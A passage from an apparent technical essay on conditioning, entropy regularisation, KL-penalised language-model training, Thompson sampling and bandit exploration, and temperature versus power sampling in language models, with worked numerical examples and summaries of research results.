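where b is the policy that produced the data. This is conditioning on success again, with "the return was g" as the success. In records where the safe action and the gamble are equally common, asking for a return of 3 always produces the gamble, which averages 0. Asking for 1 always produces the safe action.

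| Method (β = 1 where it applies) | Chance of the safe action | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50% | 0.50 |
| Condition on success, with probability ∝ exp(reward) | 21% | 0.21 |
| Same, with the world's odds held fixed | 73% | 0.73 |
| Condition on success that rises in a straight line with reward | 57% | 0.57 |
| Ask for a return of 3 | 0% | 0 |
| Ask for a return of 1 | 100% | 1 |

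An agent that conditions on success can still choose badly when given the right target. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a task with three actions. One always returns 1, the best available average. The other two are gambles, one of which returns 1 half the time but averages −2.5. The data contain all three actions equally often, so a third of the records with a return of 1 come from that gamble. An agent asked for a return of 1 therefore gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17, and more data won't help.

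Paster and colleagues prove that an agent trained in this way can reliably achieve a goal only if knowing that the goal was reached gives no extra information about how chance events turned out. This is Levine's requirement, applied to the choice of target. Their method, ESPER, therefore groups the records so that the group labels carry no information about luck. One network learns to predict the next state from the label and the history, while another adjusts the labels to make that prediction worse. ESPER then replaces each record's return with the average return of its group and trains the agent on those averages. For the safe action and the gamble, the groups could be the two actions, with average returns of 1 and 0.

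"You Can't Count on Luck" compares ESPER with return-conditioning and with CQL, a method that estimates values. The scores below come from three training runs each, on a scale where the best possible average is 1.

| Task | Return-conditioning | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four, random opponent | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 (a sliding-tile puzzle) | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

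Return-conditioning still beat conservative Q-learning (CQL) at Connect Four, so it can do well even when luck affects the outcome. But most of the standard tests involve little or no chance, so they had not exposed the weakness.

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, identify three conditions under which the method works. The target return must occur in the data with probability at least α. The world must be nearly deterministic, with a chance of at most ε that any step departs from its usual result. After each step, the target must fall by exactly the reward received. Over H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the average return then falls short of the target by at most ε(1/α + 2)H². If the world is fully deterministic and the target is the best possible return, the policy is optimal.

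In one of their examples, no target return makes the agent choose well. With ε set to 0.01, a good action returns 1 with probability 0.99, a bad one returns 1 with probability 0.01, and the policy that produced the data took the good action only 1% of the time. All returns are 0 or 1, so the best target is 1. The agent then takes the good action half the time, because the data contain as many successes from the bad action as from the good one. It succeeds 50% of the time, compared with 2% in the data and a possible 99%.

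Even without chance, the method can need a huge amount of data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a deterministic problem with H steps that takes on the order of 10^(H/2) recorded runs, or about ten billion for 20 steps. The method also can't generally combine good parts of different runs, a process researchers call "stitching". Suppose one recorded trip earns 10 on its first leg and 0 on its second, and another earns 0 and then 10, passing through the same town. No recorded trip earned 20, but a method that uses the Bellman equation values each leg separately and can join the two good ones.

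### Return-conditioning in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use and extend the method, but they disagree about its value. *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) counted more than 2,000 citations of Decision Transformer by June 2025. It cites a 2024 comparison that favoured the method over CQL and simple imitation when rewards were rare, runs were long or the data were poor. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the method a chapter but calls stitching its "central limitation".

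Much recent work changes what the policy is conditioned on. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) guides return-conditioning with estimated action values, which are part of what the original method left out. *DT-JEPA* (2026) reviews policies conditioned on demonstrations, future states and learned descriptions of the task, and concludes that this information is central to how well they generalise.

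In robotics, *π∗0.6* (2025) takes a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements and conditions it on a yes-or-no label for whether an action was better than expected. According to *ExToken* (2026), engineers first train a value function on recorded runs and use it to estimate each action's *advantage*, meaning how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. They then train the robot's policy to predict actions given the label, and the policy can learn from failed attempts as well as good ones.

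In the gambling example, if both actions are equally common, the safe action has an advantage of 0.5 and the gamble has −0.5, so asking for a better-than-average action always produces the safe one. This works only if the estimated advantage averages over the gamble's possible outcomes. An estimate from one lucky run would give the gamble an advantage of 2.5.

### Taking your own guess as evidence

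An agent can also go wrong by conditioning on its own past actions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert is told which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model learns from recordings of the expert that leave out what the expert was told.

The model makes good predictions about the expert. Before the expert chooses, it gives each box a probability of one half. Once the expert opens a box, the model correctly predicts a prize.

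Suppose the model has to choose a box itself. It samples one from its prediction, so it is guessing. If it treats the guess like one of the expert's choices, it assigns probability 1 to having found the prize, but it finds the frog half the time. Ortega and colleagues call this *self-delusion*. The expert's choice was evidence about the boxes because the location of the prize caused it, but the model's guess doesn't depend on what is in the boxes.

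The repair is to treat the agent's own actions as *interventions*. If θ is the hidden fact, a the agent's action and o what it then observes, the two ways of updating are:

- Conditioning: p(θ | a, o) ∝ p(θ) × p(a | θ) × p(o | θ, a)
- Intervening: p(θ | do(a), o) ∝ p(θ) × p(o | θ, a)

The second formula leaves out p(a | θ), the probability that the expert would have taken that action. An agent that intervenes learns from the results of its actions, but not from the fact that it took them.

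The difference grows over repeated choices. Suppose the good box holds a prize 80% of the time and the other one 20%, and the expert always opens the good box. A model that guesses box 1 and conditions on its guess becomes certain that box 1 is good, however many frogs it finds there. Its first guess is wrong half the time, and it then keeps opening the worse box. A model that treats its guess as an intervention and finds a frog lowers the probability that box 1 is good from 50% to 20%, and opens box 1 next time with a probability of 20%. This amounts to drawing a hypothesis from its beliefs and doing what the expert would do if that hypothesis were true, which is known as Thompson sampling.

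Conditioning on a goal can create the same false evidence. Suppose a commuter leaves early or late equally often, and the roads are clear half the time. She always gets to work on time if she leaves early, but if she leaves late she is on time only when the roads are clear. The roads were therefore clear on two-thirds of the days she was on time. A model that conditions on being on time will overestimate the chance of clear roads today, and will leave late a third of the time. This is a mistake because the agent chooses the goal, and that choice isn't evidence about traffic.

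The repair requires knowing what causes what, which a record of actions and results doesn't always show. If the model's observations include the prize's location, conditioning and intervening give the same answer. Ortega and colleagues note that rich observations often reveal enough about the task to limit the problem. They also show that a system can learn either kind of update, depending on the error signals used to train it.

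### What entropy-regularised training achieves in practice

Holding the world's odds fixed leads to a practical training method called soft actor-critic, introduced in 2018. It trains one neural network to estimate action values that include future entropy bonuses, and another to choose actions, moving its distribution towards the softmax of those values. According to *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025), the method has outperformed many alternatives on standard tests with continuous movements. Researchers usually attribute this to better exploration, easier optimisation and robustness to disturbances.

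*Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) proves that the entropy-regularised objective is equivalent to a worst-case return when an adversary may change the rewards within certain limits. In a simple version, the adversary sees the policy and may change the rewards of 10, 9 and 0 as long as exp(old reward − new reward) averages at most 1 across the three actions. Lowering one reward then requires raising others. Against an agent that always takes A, the adversary can lower A's reward from 10 to almost 8.90. Against softmax at β = 1, its best attack makes all three actions worth 9.21. Spreading its choices protects the agent from an opponent who knows its policy, as in rock-paper-scissors.

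The proof for changes in how the world works is more limited. It gives only a lower bound on the worst-case return, and it applies only if the agent trains on a modified, more pessimistic reward, which may require a good model of the world to calculate. The range of disturbances the guarantee covers grows with the policy's entropy, and in the experiments only a large entropy bonus (a low β) gave much protection.

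Eysenbach and Levine trained simulated robots to push a puck to a goal, then put an obstacle in the way. A robot trained on reward alone always used the same route and almost always hit the obstacle. One trained with the entropy bonus had learned many routes and often got round the obstacle. In another experiment, robots learned to insert a peg in a hole. Both kinds succeeded nearly every time when an adversary moved the hole slightly. Only the entropy-trained robot still succeeded when the hole moved by 1.5 or 2 centimetres, and both failed when it moved further.

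Adding random noise to an ordinary policy doesn't have the same effect as entropy training. In a navigation task, noise helped an ordinary agent get round a new obstacle but also sent it into penalised areas. The entropy-trained agent moved precisely when it was near those areas and varied its route where that was safe.

The entropy bonus can also lead an agent to choose a worse future because the agent can vary its actions more there without losing reward. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which an agent first chooses between a good and a bad state, then picks a number between −1 and 1. In the good state, the agent earns 1 for a number between −0.1 and 0.1 and −20 for any other. In the bad state, it earns −1 for every number.

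A good policy must keep to a tenth of the range in the good state but can use the whole range in the bad state. For a continuous range, the entropy of a uniform choice is the logarithm of the range's width, which can be negative. Ignoring a small discount, at β = 1 the good state is worth about 1 + log 0.2 = −0.61 and the bad state −1 + log 2 = −0.31. The agent therefore prefers the bad state, although it could earn 1 in the good one. More training won't change this preference, because it is correct for the entropy-regularised problem. Raising β above about 1.15 would reverse it.

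Zhang and colleagues prove that adding suitable states to any decision problem with continuous actions can make the entropy-regularised solution as bad as the worst policy, without changing the true optimum. Such cases may be contrived, but the researchers found the same pattern in simulated machines. Soft actor-critic was worse at steering a fast vehicle, flying a quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot than PPO, a popular method that doesn't build entropy into its values. At critical moments, only a narrow range of actions could prevent failure, and the entropy bonus made other actions look better. Soft actor-critic learned to fly a simplified model of the quadrotor well but always failed with a realistic one.

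It did better than PPO on three other tasks, including a hopping robot and getting round a wall. In those tasks, the bonus favoured moves that looked poor at the time but led to better strategies. When Zhang and colleagues changed the method to ignore the bonus wherever it distorted the values too much, performance improved on the vehicle and quadrotor tasks. They don't propose this as a practical fix, because comparing the values across all actions becomes unrealistic in larger problems. The results are consistent with Eysenbach and Levine's. Entropy helps when there are many ways to succeed, but hurts performance when success depends on a few precise actions.

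### Updating a language model on reward

Engineers who train language models on human feedback usually apply the KL penalty described earlier, with the model's original distribution over texts as the reference policy. To prove that the best policy has the form given there, we define

π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(β × r(x)) / Z,

where x is a text, π₀ is the reference policy, r is the reward and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective gives

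E[r] − (1/β) × KL(π, π₀) = (1/β) × log Z − (1/β) × KL(π, π*).

Log Z doesn't depend on π, and the last divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. (If the reward is the logarithm of the reference probability itself, this raises the model's probabilities to the power 1 + β, which is known as power sampling.)

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule. The original model is the prior, exp(β × reward) is the strength of the evidence, and the trained model approximates the posterior. In the earlier example, the reference policy was 8 times as likely to choose C (worth 0) as A (worth 10). At β = 0.1, the evidence multiplies the odds of A over C by 2.72, so C is still about 3 times as likely as A. At β = 1, it multiplies them by 22,026, which outweighs the prior.

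Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or splits it among texts that tie for the highest score. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward and perfect training. They also illustrate plain conditioning with a model that must never curse. If it discards every text that contains a curse, the remaining texts keep their relative probabilities.

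Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that reward maximisation is the wrong framework for this kind of training. Maximising reward alone makes models degenerate, while a method that moves the model towards a target distribution without maximising reward works about as well as the usual one. This shows that reward maximisation isn't necessary, but the usual description is still correct, because π* is both the posterior and the policy that maximises the penalised reward. Like Levine's definition of the success variable, the Bayesian reading assumes the exponential without justifying it. They also admit that this reading gives little guidance on choosing settings such as β.

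The paper also notes that its account doesn't explain why average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training on human feedback. The formula does give this relationship if rewards under the reference model are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, because the gain is then σ × √(2 × KL). But this result compares the best policies at different values of β, and doesn't describe the path training takes between them.

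The explicit penalty may matter less in practice than in the formula. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that training with the penalty often differs little from stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from the original. At the same distance, models trained with the penalty scored higher on the reward model but no better on the true measure of quality.

Conditioning is safer for a single text than for the gamble because nothing random happens between writing the text and scoring it. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) states the same equivalence for whole sequences of an agent's states. If those sequences include events the agent doesn't control, such as a website's replies or a customer's decisions, reweighting them by exp(β × reward) also makes lucky events more likely. The agent can then make the same mistake as the agent that picked the gamble 79% of the time,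 unless it reweights only its own actions.

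## Does acting on a sampled belief help an agent that is still learning?

An agent that is still learning what its actions are worth has a reason to try some that don't look best. The standard model of this situation is the *multi-armed bandit*, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler faces several machines, each with a fixed but unknown chance of paying out. Every play can win money and gives the gambler information about that machine.

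*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) calls an agent *greedy* if it always plays the machine with the highest estimated win rate. Such an agent can get stuck on an inferior machine. Suppose it starts out thinking every win rate equally likely, so its estimate for an untried machine is 50%. If the first machine it plays pays 70% of the time, there is a 40% chance that its wins there will stay ahead of its losses forever. Its estimate for that machine then stays above 50%, so it never tries another, even one that pays 90% of the time.

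The ε-greedy rule avoids this by sometimes picking a machine at random, but it wastes many of those picks. Russo and colleagues describe an agent that has won 600 times in 1,000 plays on one machine, 400 times in 1,000 on a second, and twice in five plays on a third. The second machine is almost certainly worse than the first, while the third could easily be better, but an ε-greedy agent explores the second and third equally often.

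### Thompson sampling with two slot machines

In 1933 William Thompson proposed a better rule, which he meant for choosing treatments in medical trials. On each play, the agent does three things:

1. It draws one possible win rate for each machine from its beliefs about that machine.
2. It plays the machine with the highest draw.
3. It updates its beliefs about that machine, depending on whether it won.

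Suppose the left machine has paid out twice in three plays and the agent has never played the right one. If every win rate was equally likely at the start, the probability density of a win rate x after w wins and l losses is proportional to x^w × (1 − x)^l. The mean of that distribution is (w + 1)/(w + l + 2), which is 0.6 for the left machine and 0.5 for the right. The agent might draw a win rate of 0.55 for the left machine and 0.71 for the right, and it would then play the right one.

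The right machine gets the higher draw 40% of the time. This chance falls to 20% if the agent plays that machine and loses, and rises to 60% if it plays and wins. The table compares these figures with those of a softmax agent that uses only the estimates, with β set to about 4.05 so that the two agents' figures match in the first row.

| Record so far | Estimates (left, right) | Thompson sampling plays right | Softmax plays right |
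|---|---|---|---|
| Left: 2 wins in 3. Right: untried | 0.60, 0.50 | 40% | 40% |
| Same, then right loses once | 0.60, 0.33 | 20% | 25% |
| Same, but right wins once | 0.60, 0.67 | 60% | 57% |
| Left: 600 wins in 1,000. Right: 500 in 1,000 | 0.60, 0.50 | A few times in a million | 40% |

The main difference, shown in the last row, is that an agent using softmax at a fixed β keeps playing the worse machine 40% of the time, however much evidence it has, while an agent using Thompson sampling chooses less randomly as it learns. With Thompson sampling, the agent draws a belief at random and always maximises expected utility under that belief. It therefore chooses each machine with the probability that the machine is the best one, given what the agent has seen. In the example with three machines, it plays them about 82%, 0% and 18% of the time.

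Thompson sampling also violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition behind the softmax rule. Pitis gives an example with three actions. Action *a* is worth 2 or 5, action *b* is worth 0 or 4, and all four combinations are equally likely. If only these two are available, *a* is better in three of the four combinations, so the agent picks it with odds of 3 to 1. If action *c*, which is always worth 3, is also available, it is the best action when *a* is worth 2 and *b* is worth 0. Action *a* is then best in two combinations and *b* in one, so the odds between them fall to 2 to 1.

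This is sometimes an advantage. A traveller who knows that the red and blue buses are identical draws one value for both, so adding the blue bus doesn't affect how often she takes the train. But it can also be wasteful. In Pitis's example, the agent takes *c* a quarter of the time, although *c* is worth less on average than *a* (3 against 3.5) and the agent already knows everything about *c*.

### Regret

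Researchers judge learning rules by their *regret*, which is how much the agent loses by not knowing the best machine from the start. Over T plays it is

Regret(T) = Σ (θ* − θₜ),

where θ* is the win rate of the best machine and θₜ is that of the machine the agent plays at time t. A greedy agent stuck on the 70% machine when another pays 90% has a regret of 0.2 per play, or 200 wins over 1,000 plays. Because it has a fixed chance of getting stuck, its average regret grows in proportion to T.

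*A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi, 2025) uses earlier results to show that the average regret of Thompson sampling over T plays grows no faster than the square root of T. A hundred times as many plays therefore raises the limit on regret only tenfold, so the average loss per play shrinks towards zero. No rule can guarantee a slower rate of growth across all such problems. The proof squares the expected loss on each play and adds up the squares. For Thompson sampling, this sum has a finite average C, even over endless play, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the average total loss over T plays is at most √(C × T).

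The proof assumes that rewards are rarely extreme and averages over problems drawn from the agent's starting beliefs, so it guarantees nothing if those beliefs rule out the truth. For slot machines with fixed win rates, Russo and colleagues cite proofs that regret eventually grows only with the logarithm of T, the slowest rate possible for a rule that works well whatever the win rates are. They also simulated machines that paid out 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. After 1,000 plays, Thompson sampling chose the best machine in the great majority of 10,000 runs, while the greedy agent often remained stuck on a worse one. Researchers largely ignored Thompson's rule until about 2010, but companies including Microsoft, Google and Netflix have since used it.

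When a task takes several steps, the agent has to keep its sampled belief long enough to act on it. Suppose each trip lasts ten steps and starts in the middle of a corridor, with a prize at one end, ten steps away. If the agent draws a belief about where the prize is and keeps it for the whole trip, it reaches one end on the first trip and learns which end has the prize. If it draws a new belief at every step, it wanders back and forth and reaches the prize on average once in 1,024 trips.

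### The exact solution needs no randomness

None of this proves that a learner ought to randomise. An exact Bayesian learner treats its beliefs as part of the state, so the value of a play includes the likely payout and what the agent could later gain from the information. Some fixed choice is then at least as good as any random one, by the averaging argument.

For example, suppose an agent can play one machine that it knows pays out 60% of the time, or a new machine whose win rate is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. With three plays left, it should stay with the known machine, which gives it 1.8 wins on average, compared with 1.78 if it tries the new one first. With four plays left, it should try the new machine first, for an average of 2.43 wins instead of 2.4. Thompson sampling tries the new machine first 40% of the time in both cases, because it ignores how many plays are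 left. Over four plays it averages about 2.33 wins, fewer than the 2.4 the agent would get by always playing the known machine.

The best-known exact solution is the *Gittins index* of 1979, which applies when the machines are independent and rewards count for less the later they come. It gives each machine a score that includes the value of learning about it, and the agent plays the machine with the highest score. Finding the scores requires working out when it would be best to stop playing each machine, which takes far more computation than drawing a few random numbers. If playing one machine also gives information about another, the theorem no longer holds, and finding the best policy is usually infeasible. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore presents Thompson sampling as a common approximation to a Bayesian calculation that is infeasible to carry out in full.

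Some other approximations also take little computation but don't randomise. One is the *upper confidence bound* rule, or UCB, which adds a bonus to each machine's estimate and picks the machine with the highest total. The bonus is larger the less often the agent has played that machine. Russo and colleagues compared UCB with Thompson sampling on simulated recommendations over 20,000 rounds. When the program chose 100 of 1,000 items to show each user, Thompson sampling had a regret of 72, against 1,223 for a standard version of UCB and 115 for one tuned to the task. When it chose 10 of 50 items, the tuned version had a lower regret than Thompson sampling, 160 against 183. So Thompson sampling needed less tuning, but a rule without any randomness could beat it.

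Thompson sampling can also miss useful information because it only takes actions that might be the best. In an example from Russo and colleagues, exactly one of, say, 100 actions gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0. An additional action never gives more than ½, but its reward reveals which of the 100 is the best. An agent that valued information would take that action first. An agent using Thompson sampling never takes it, and tries about 50 of the others on average before finding the best one.

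Qu and colleagues point out the opposite mistake, exploring for no benefit. Suppose the agent knows less about the machine with the higher expected payout. Playing that machine is better for both earning and learning, but an agent using Thompson sampling still often plays the other. In their example, the agent expects payouts of 1 and −1, with standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, and plays the second machine about 42% of the time.

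They do find an objective for which the best learning policy is random. It minimises the sum of the squared expected losses, which makes one large expected loss worse than several small ones with the same total. Suppose a known machine pays 0, and the agent's belief about an unknown one is a bell curve with mean −1 and standard deviation 1. The best policy tries the unknown machine 8% of the time, compared with 16% for Thompson sampling. If the mean is −0.2, it tries the unknown machine every time, compared with 42%. In their simulations, this policy had much lower ordinary regret than Thompson sampling. But the randomness comes from squaring the losses, much as softmax comes from adding an entropy bonus, so an agent that cares only about its expected total reward has no such reason to randomise.

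### When random choice did twice as well

Some experiments seem to show that maximising is worse than choosing at random. Belavkin (2005), in *Acting Irrationally to Improve Performance in Stochastic Worlds*, simulated agents in a row of five cells, where rewards appeared at various rates. Each agent could move left, move right or stay, and kept a count of which actions had led to rewards. Belavkin compared three ways of using those counts:

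- The maximiser took the action with the highest estimated chance of success.
- The second agent looked only at past successes and picked each action in proportion to how often it had led to one, which is a form of conditioning on success.
- The third agent drew one imagined outcome for each action, success or failure, and took an action with the best outcome.

The random agents collected almost twice as many rewards as the maximiser when rewards followed a regular alternating pattern, and did about as well when rewards had no pattern.

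The third agent resembles Thompson sampling, but it samples an outcome for each machine instead of a win rate, and it breaks ties with a coin toss. If two machines pay 60% and 50% of the time, this agent plays the better one only 55% of the time, however long it plays after learning those rates, whereas Thompson sampling would settle on the better machine.

Belavkin's maximiser was greedy, since it gave no value to information. A maximiser that valued information would have tried other cells early, while it still had time to use what it learned, and then settled on the most rewarding ones. Given accurate starting beliefs and enough computing power, it would have collected at least as much on average as either random agent. The result shows how much reward an agent can lose by ignoring the value of information, but it is not evidence against maximising expected utility over the whole run.

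The essay *Worse Than Random* makes a more general version of this point: adding randomness improves an algorithm only if some step was doing worse than random. Its example is a program that repeatedly enters 0-0-0-0 into a lock with 160,000 combinations. Entering random combinations is much better and takes 160,000 tries on average, but going through the combinations in order takes about half as many. This argument doesn't help an agent that lacks the resources to find the better fixed method, which is the usual situation in learning problems.

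### People who match the odds

Suppose someone repeatedly predicts which of two lights will come on next, and the left one comes on at random 70% of the time. Always predicting left is correct 70% of the time. *Probability matching* means predicting left on 70% of occasions and right on 30%, which is correct 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time.

People often match in experiments of this kind, but David Shanks and colleagues reported in 2002 that large proportions of their participants learned to choose the better option nearly every time when they had large payments, regular feedback and long training. So matching seems to be a habit that people can drop when it is worth the effort.

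Some researchers also call Thompson sampling "probability matching", but it matches the probability that left is the *better prediction*, rather than the probability that left comes on. If left has come on 7 times in 10, the first probability is about 89%. After 70 times in 100 it is more than 99.99%, so the agent almost always predicts left and is right almost 70% of the time. Learning can therefore explain some variety in people's early predictions, but not a 70–30 split that continues after hundreds of rounds. *Reinforcement Learning* points to separate evidence that people use something like Thompson sampling when they explore.

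Another explanation is that people think of only one or a few possibilities before they decide. If each outcome comes to mind with a chance equal to its probability, someone who acts on the first one they imagine will choose each outcome about as often as it occurs. Edward Vul and colleagues argued in 2014 that this can be the best policy when imagining outcomes takes time, because deciding quickly leaves more time for other decisions.

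We can check this with the 70% example. Suppose a correct answer gains a point, a wrong one loses a point, each sample takes one second, and the person follows the majority of the samples. The last three columns show the average points gained per minute, depending on how long each decision takes to carry out.

| Samples | Correct | 2 seconds to act | 10 seconds to act | 60 seconds to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
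| 1 | 58% | 3.2 | 0.87 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 61% | 2.7 | 1.05 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 63% | 2.3 | 1.08 | 0.25 |
| 15 | 68% | 1.3 | 0.86 | 0.29 |

If acting takes two seconds, one sample is best, even though the person is wrong 42% of the time. If it takes ten seconds, five samples are best, and if it takes a minute, about fifteen are. The argument works for a stream of new decisions, but it is a poor defence of matching in the experiment with the lights, where a person could work out the answer once and remember it.

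A few samples also easily miss rare disasters. Ten samples will miss an event with a 1% probability about 90% of the time. Brockbank and colleagues explain that a person could instead sample outcomes in proportion to their probability times importance. This leads to better choices but makes disasters seem more common than they are. With only a few samples, no single method gives unbiased answers about both what is likely and what to do.

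### Language models as explorers

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) found that language models often explore little, even though they produce text by sampling. The researchers gave three sizes of Google's Gemma2 model bandit problems described in words, with 50 plays each. When the models wrote out their reasoning first, the smallest tried an average of 40% of the ten possible actions and the two larger ones 65%. Without written reasoning, all three tried only about 25%. The models usually stopped trying new actions after about ten plays and stayed with the best they had found.

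The smallest model also tended to copy the most frequent action in the record, regardless of its reward. When one action appeared many times, the model chose it again 96% of the time, compared with 14% for the largest model.

Schmied and colleagues then asked the largest model to work out the UCB rule and follow it. Its written calculations gave the right action 87% of the time. In those cases, the model took that action only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it took the best of the actions it had already tried. The model often failed to act on its correct calculations, and more random wording wouldn't have fixed that.

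Training the smallest model on the rewards it earned increased the share of actions it tried by 12 percentage points. Adding a bonus for untried actions during training raised that share from 50% to 70%. The most effective change was to have the models try every action once at the start. The largest model then did almost as well as the UCB rule, so it could use the information from those first tries.

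Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, had language models carry out the steps of Thompson sampling explicitly. One model keeps a written summary of what the agent believes and how sure it is. A second reads the summary and proposes one way the world might be. A third acts as if that proposal were true. After each round, the first model updates the summary.

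The test used five slot machines, one paying 60% of the time and the others 40%. The results depended on the second model's *temperature* (1/β for its choice of words). At a temperature of 1 or below, its proposals often favoured the machine with the most wins so far, so the agent behaved greedily. At 1.2, the agent had lower regret over 100 plays than ordinary Thompson sampling, though in only 20 runs. A language model asked for a random draw from its beliefs may not draw with the right probabilities.

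The method also worked on problems that are hard to describe with standard probability distributions. In the word-guessing game Wordle and in a puzzle with 720 possible lock codes, it found the answer with fewer failures than other designs for language-model agents, although none of its instructions told the models to explore. In a customer-service task, the agent did worse when its starting beliefs ruled out the truth, that is, when its initial list of possible faults left out the real one.

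In a test with a simulated river, performance depended heavily on the underlying model. The agent could drift downstream for a reward of 0.005 or swim upstream for a reward of 1. The method failed with GPT-4o, but with the stronger reasoning model o1-mini it did as well as the standard algorithm on a short river. On a longer river, the model's planning failed again. The stronger model didn't help Reflexion, an agent that writes itself advice after each attempt. With either model, it stopped trying to swim upstream and took the small reward. Both studies used models that newer ones have long since overtaken, so their failure rates are weak evidence of what current systems can do.

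## Do language models act sensibly by sampling?

The models in those bandit experiments generated their plans and choices by sampling, as language models normally do. A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score that depends on the text so far, turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax rule, and draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. It adds that token to the text and repeats these steps until it draws a token that marks the end. The text so far is the state, each token is an action, and the model's probabilities form a stochastic policy.

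A *base model* has been through only the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text that people wrote. Its probabilities measure how likely a continuation is, not how good. If it assigns a probability of 70% to the right answer to a sum, then when sampled it writes a wrong answer 30% of the time. People do the same kind of thing when they match the odds in guessing which light will come on.

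*Temperature*, which is 1/β in the softmax rule, controls how random the draws are. At a temperature of τ, the model raises each token's learned probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to 1, so a temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at a temperature of ½, and 0.94, 0.06 and 0.0007 at ¼. At 0, the model always takes the most likely token.

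A low temperature helps because a long answer gives the model many chances to make a mistake. If each of 600 tokens has a 0.1% chance of being a fatal mistake at a temperature of 1, the model avoids fatal mistakes only 55% of the time. At a temperature of ¼, the chance for each token falls to about one in a trillion. But lowering the temperature doesn't help when the mistake is the most likely token.

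### Likely tokens and likely texts

Lowering the temperature favours likely tokens, but it can make the most likely text less likely. Suppose a model can write only three texts: ab with probability 0.45, and ba and bb with probability 0.275 each. The most likely text is ab, but the most likely first letter is b, at 0.55. At a temperature of ½, the model squares 0.45 and 0.55 and rescales, so it starts with a, and therefore writes ab, only 40% of the time, compared with 45% at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0, it always starts with b, so it never writes ab.

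The *power distribution* raises the probability of each whole text to a power α above 1, then rescales the results to sum to 1. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) explains that temperature rescales at every token, while the power distribution rescales once, over complete answers. With α = 2, the three texts have weights of 0.2025, 0.0756 and 0.0756 before rescaling, so the model writes ab 57% of the time and opens with a equally often.

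Ji, Tutunov and colleagues prove in *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) that a token's weight under the power distribution is its low-temperature weight times a factor for what can follow. The factor is the sum of the probabilities of all possible continuations, each raised to the power α. In the example, *a* has one continuation, so its factor is 1, while *b* has two equally likely ones, so its factor is ½² + ½² = ½. Multiplying the low-temperature weights of 0.2025 and 0.3025 by these factors gives 0.2025 and 0.151, so power sampling again opens with *a* 57% of the time. Low-temperature and power sampling agree on the last token because nothing follows it.

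The power distribution therefore favours tokens after which the model puts much of its probability on a few continuations. This could help with reasoning, where a plausible opening may lead to many half-convincing continuations and no good one. However, computing the factor exactly requires summing over every possible continuation, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with length.

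### Scores close to reinforcement learning, without training

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, approximate the power distribution by revising a draft at random. Their program writes 192 tokens at a temperature of ¼. It then picks a random point in the text so far, rewrites everything after it, and keeps the new version with probability

min(1, [p(new)/p(old)]^α × q(old)/q(new)).

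Here p is the model's probability for a text, and q is the probability that the rewriting step produces that text. The q terms correct for the rewriting step's tendency to produce some texts more often than others. After ten attempted revisions, the program writes the next 192 tokens and starts revising again.

In the three-text example, with α = 2 and rewriting at a temperature of ½, the program always accepts a change from ba to ab but accepts the reverse only half the time. Over a long run, it holds ab 57% of the time, which matches the power distribution.

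Karan and Du compared this with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to each practice problem, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. They used three small open models. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters, on competition mathematics (MATH500), programming (HumanEval) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). The last column is for another model, Phi-3.5-mini.

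| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA | HumanEval (Phi-3.5-mini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% | 21.3% |
| Low temperature (¼) | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% | 58.5% |
| Power sampling (α = 4) | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% | 73.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% | 13.4% |

Power sampling nearly matched reinforcement learning on mathematics and beat it on programming, without training or a program to check answers. But lowering the temperature alone accounted for 19.4 of the 25.2 points that power sampling gained on MATH500. The programming comparison is also biased towards power sampling, because the reinforcement learning used only mathematics problems, and Phi-3.5-mini was worse at programming after that training than before it.

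Power sampling also kept the answers more varied. Researchers measure this with *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. On MATH500, power sampling beat the trained model at every k above 1 and matched the base model at large k. However, it needed more computation, generating nearly nine times as many tokens per answer as ordinary sampling.

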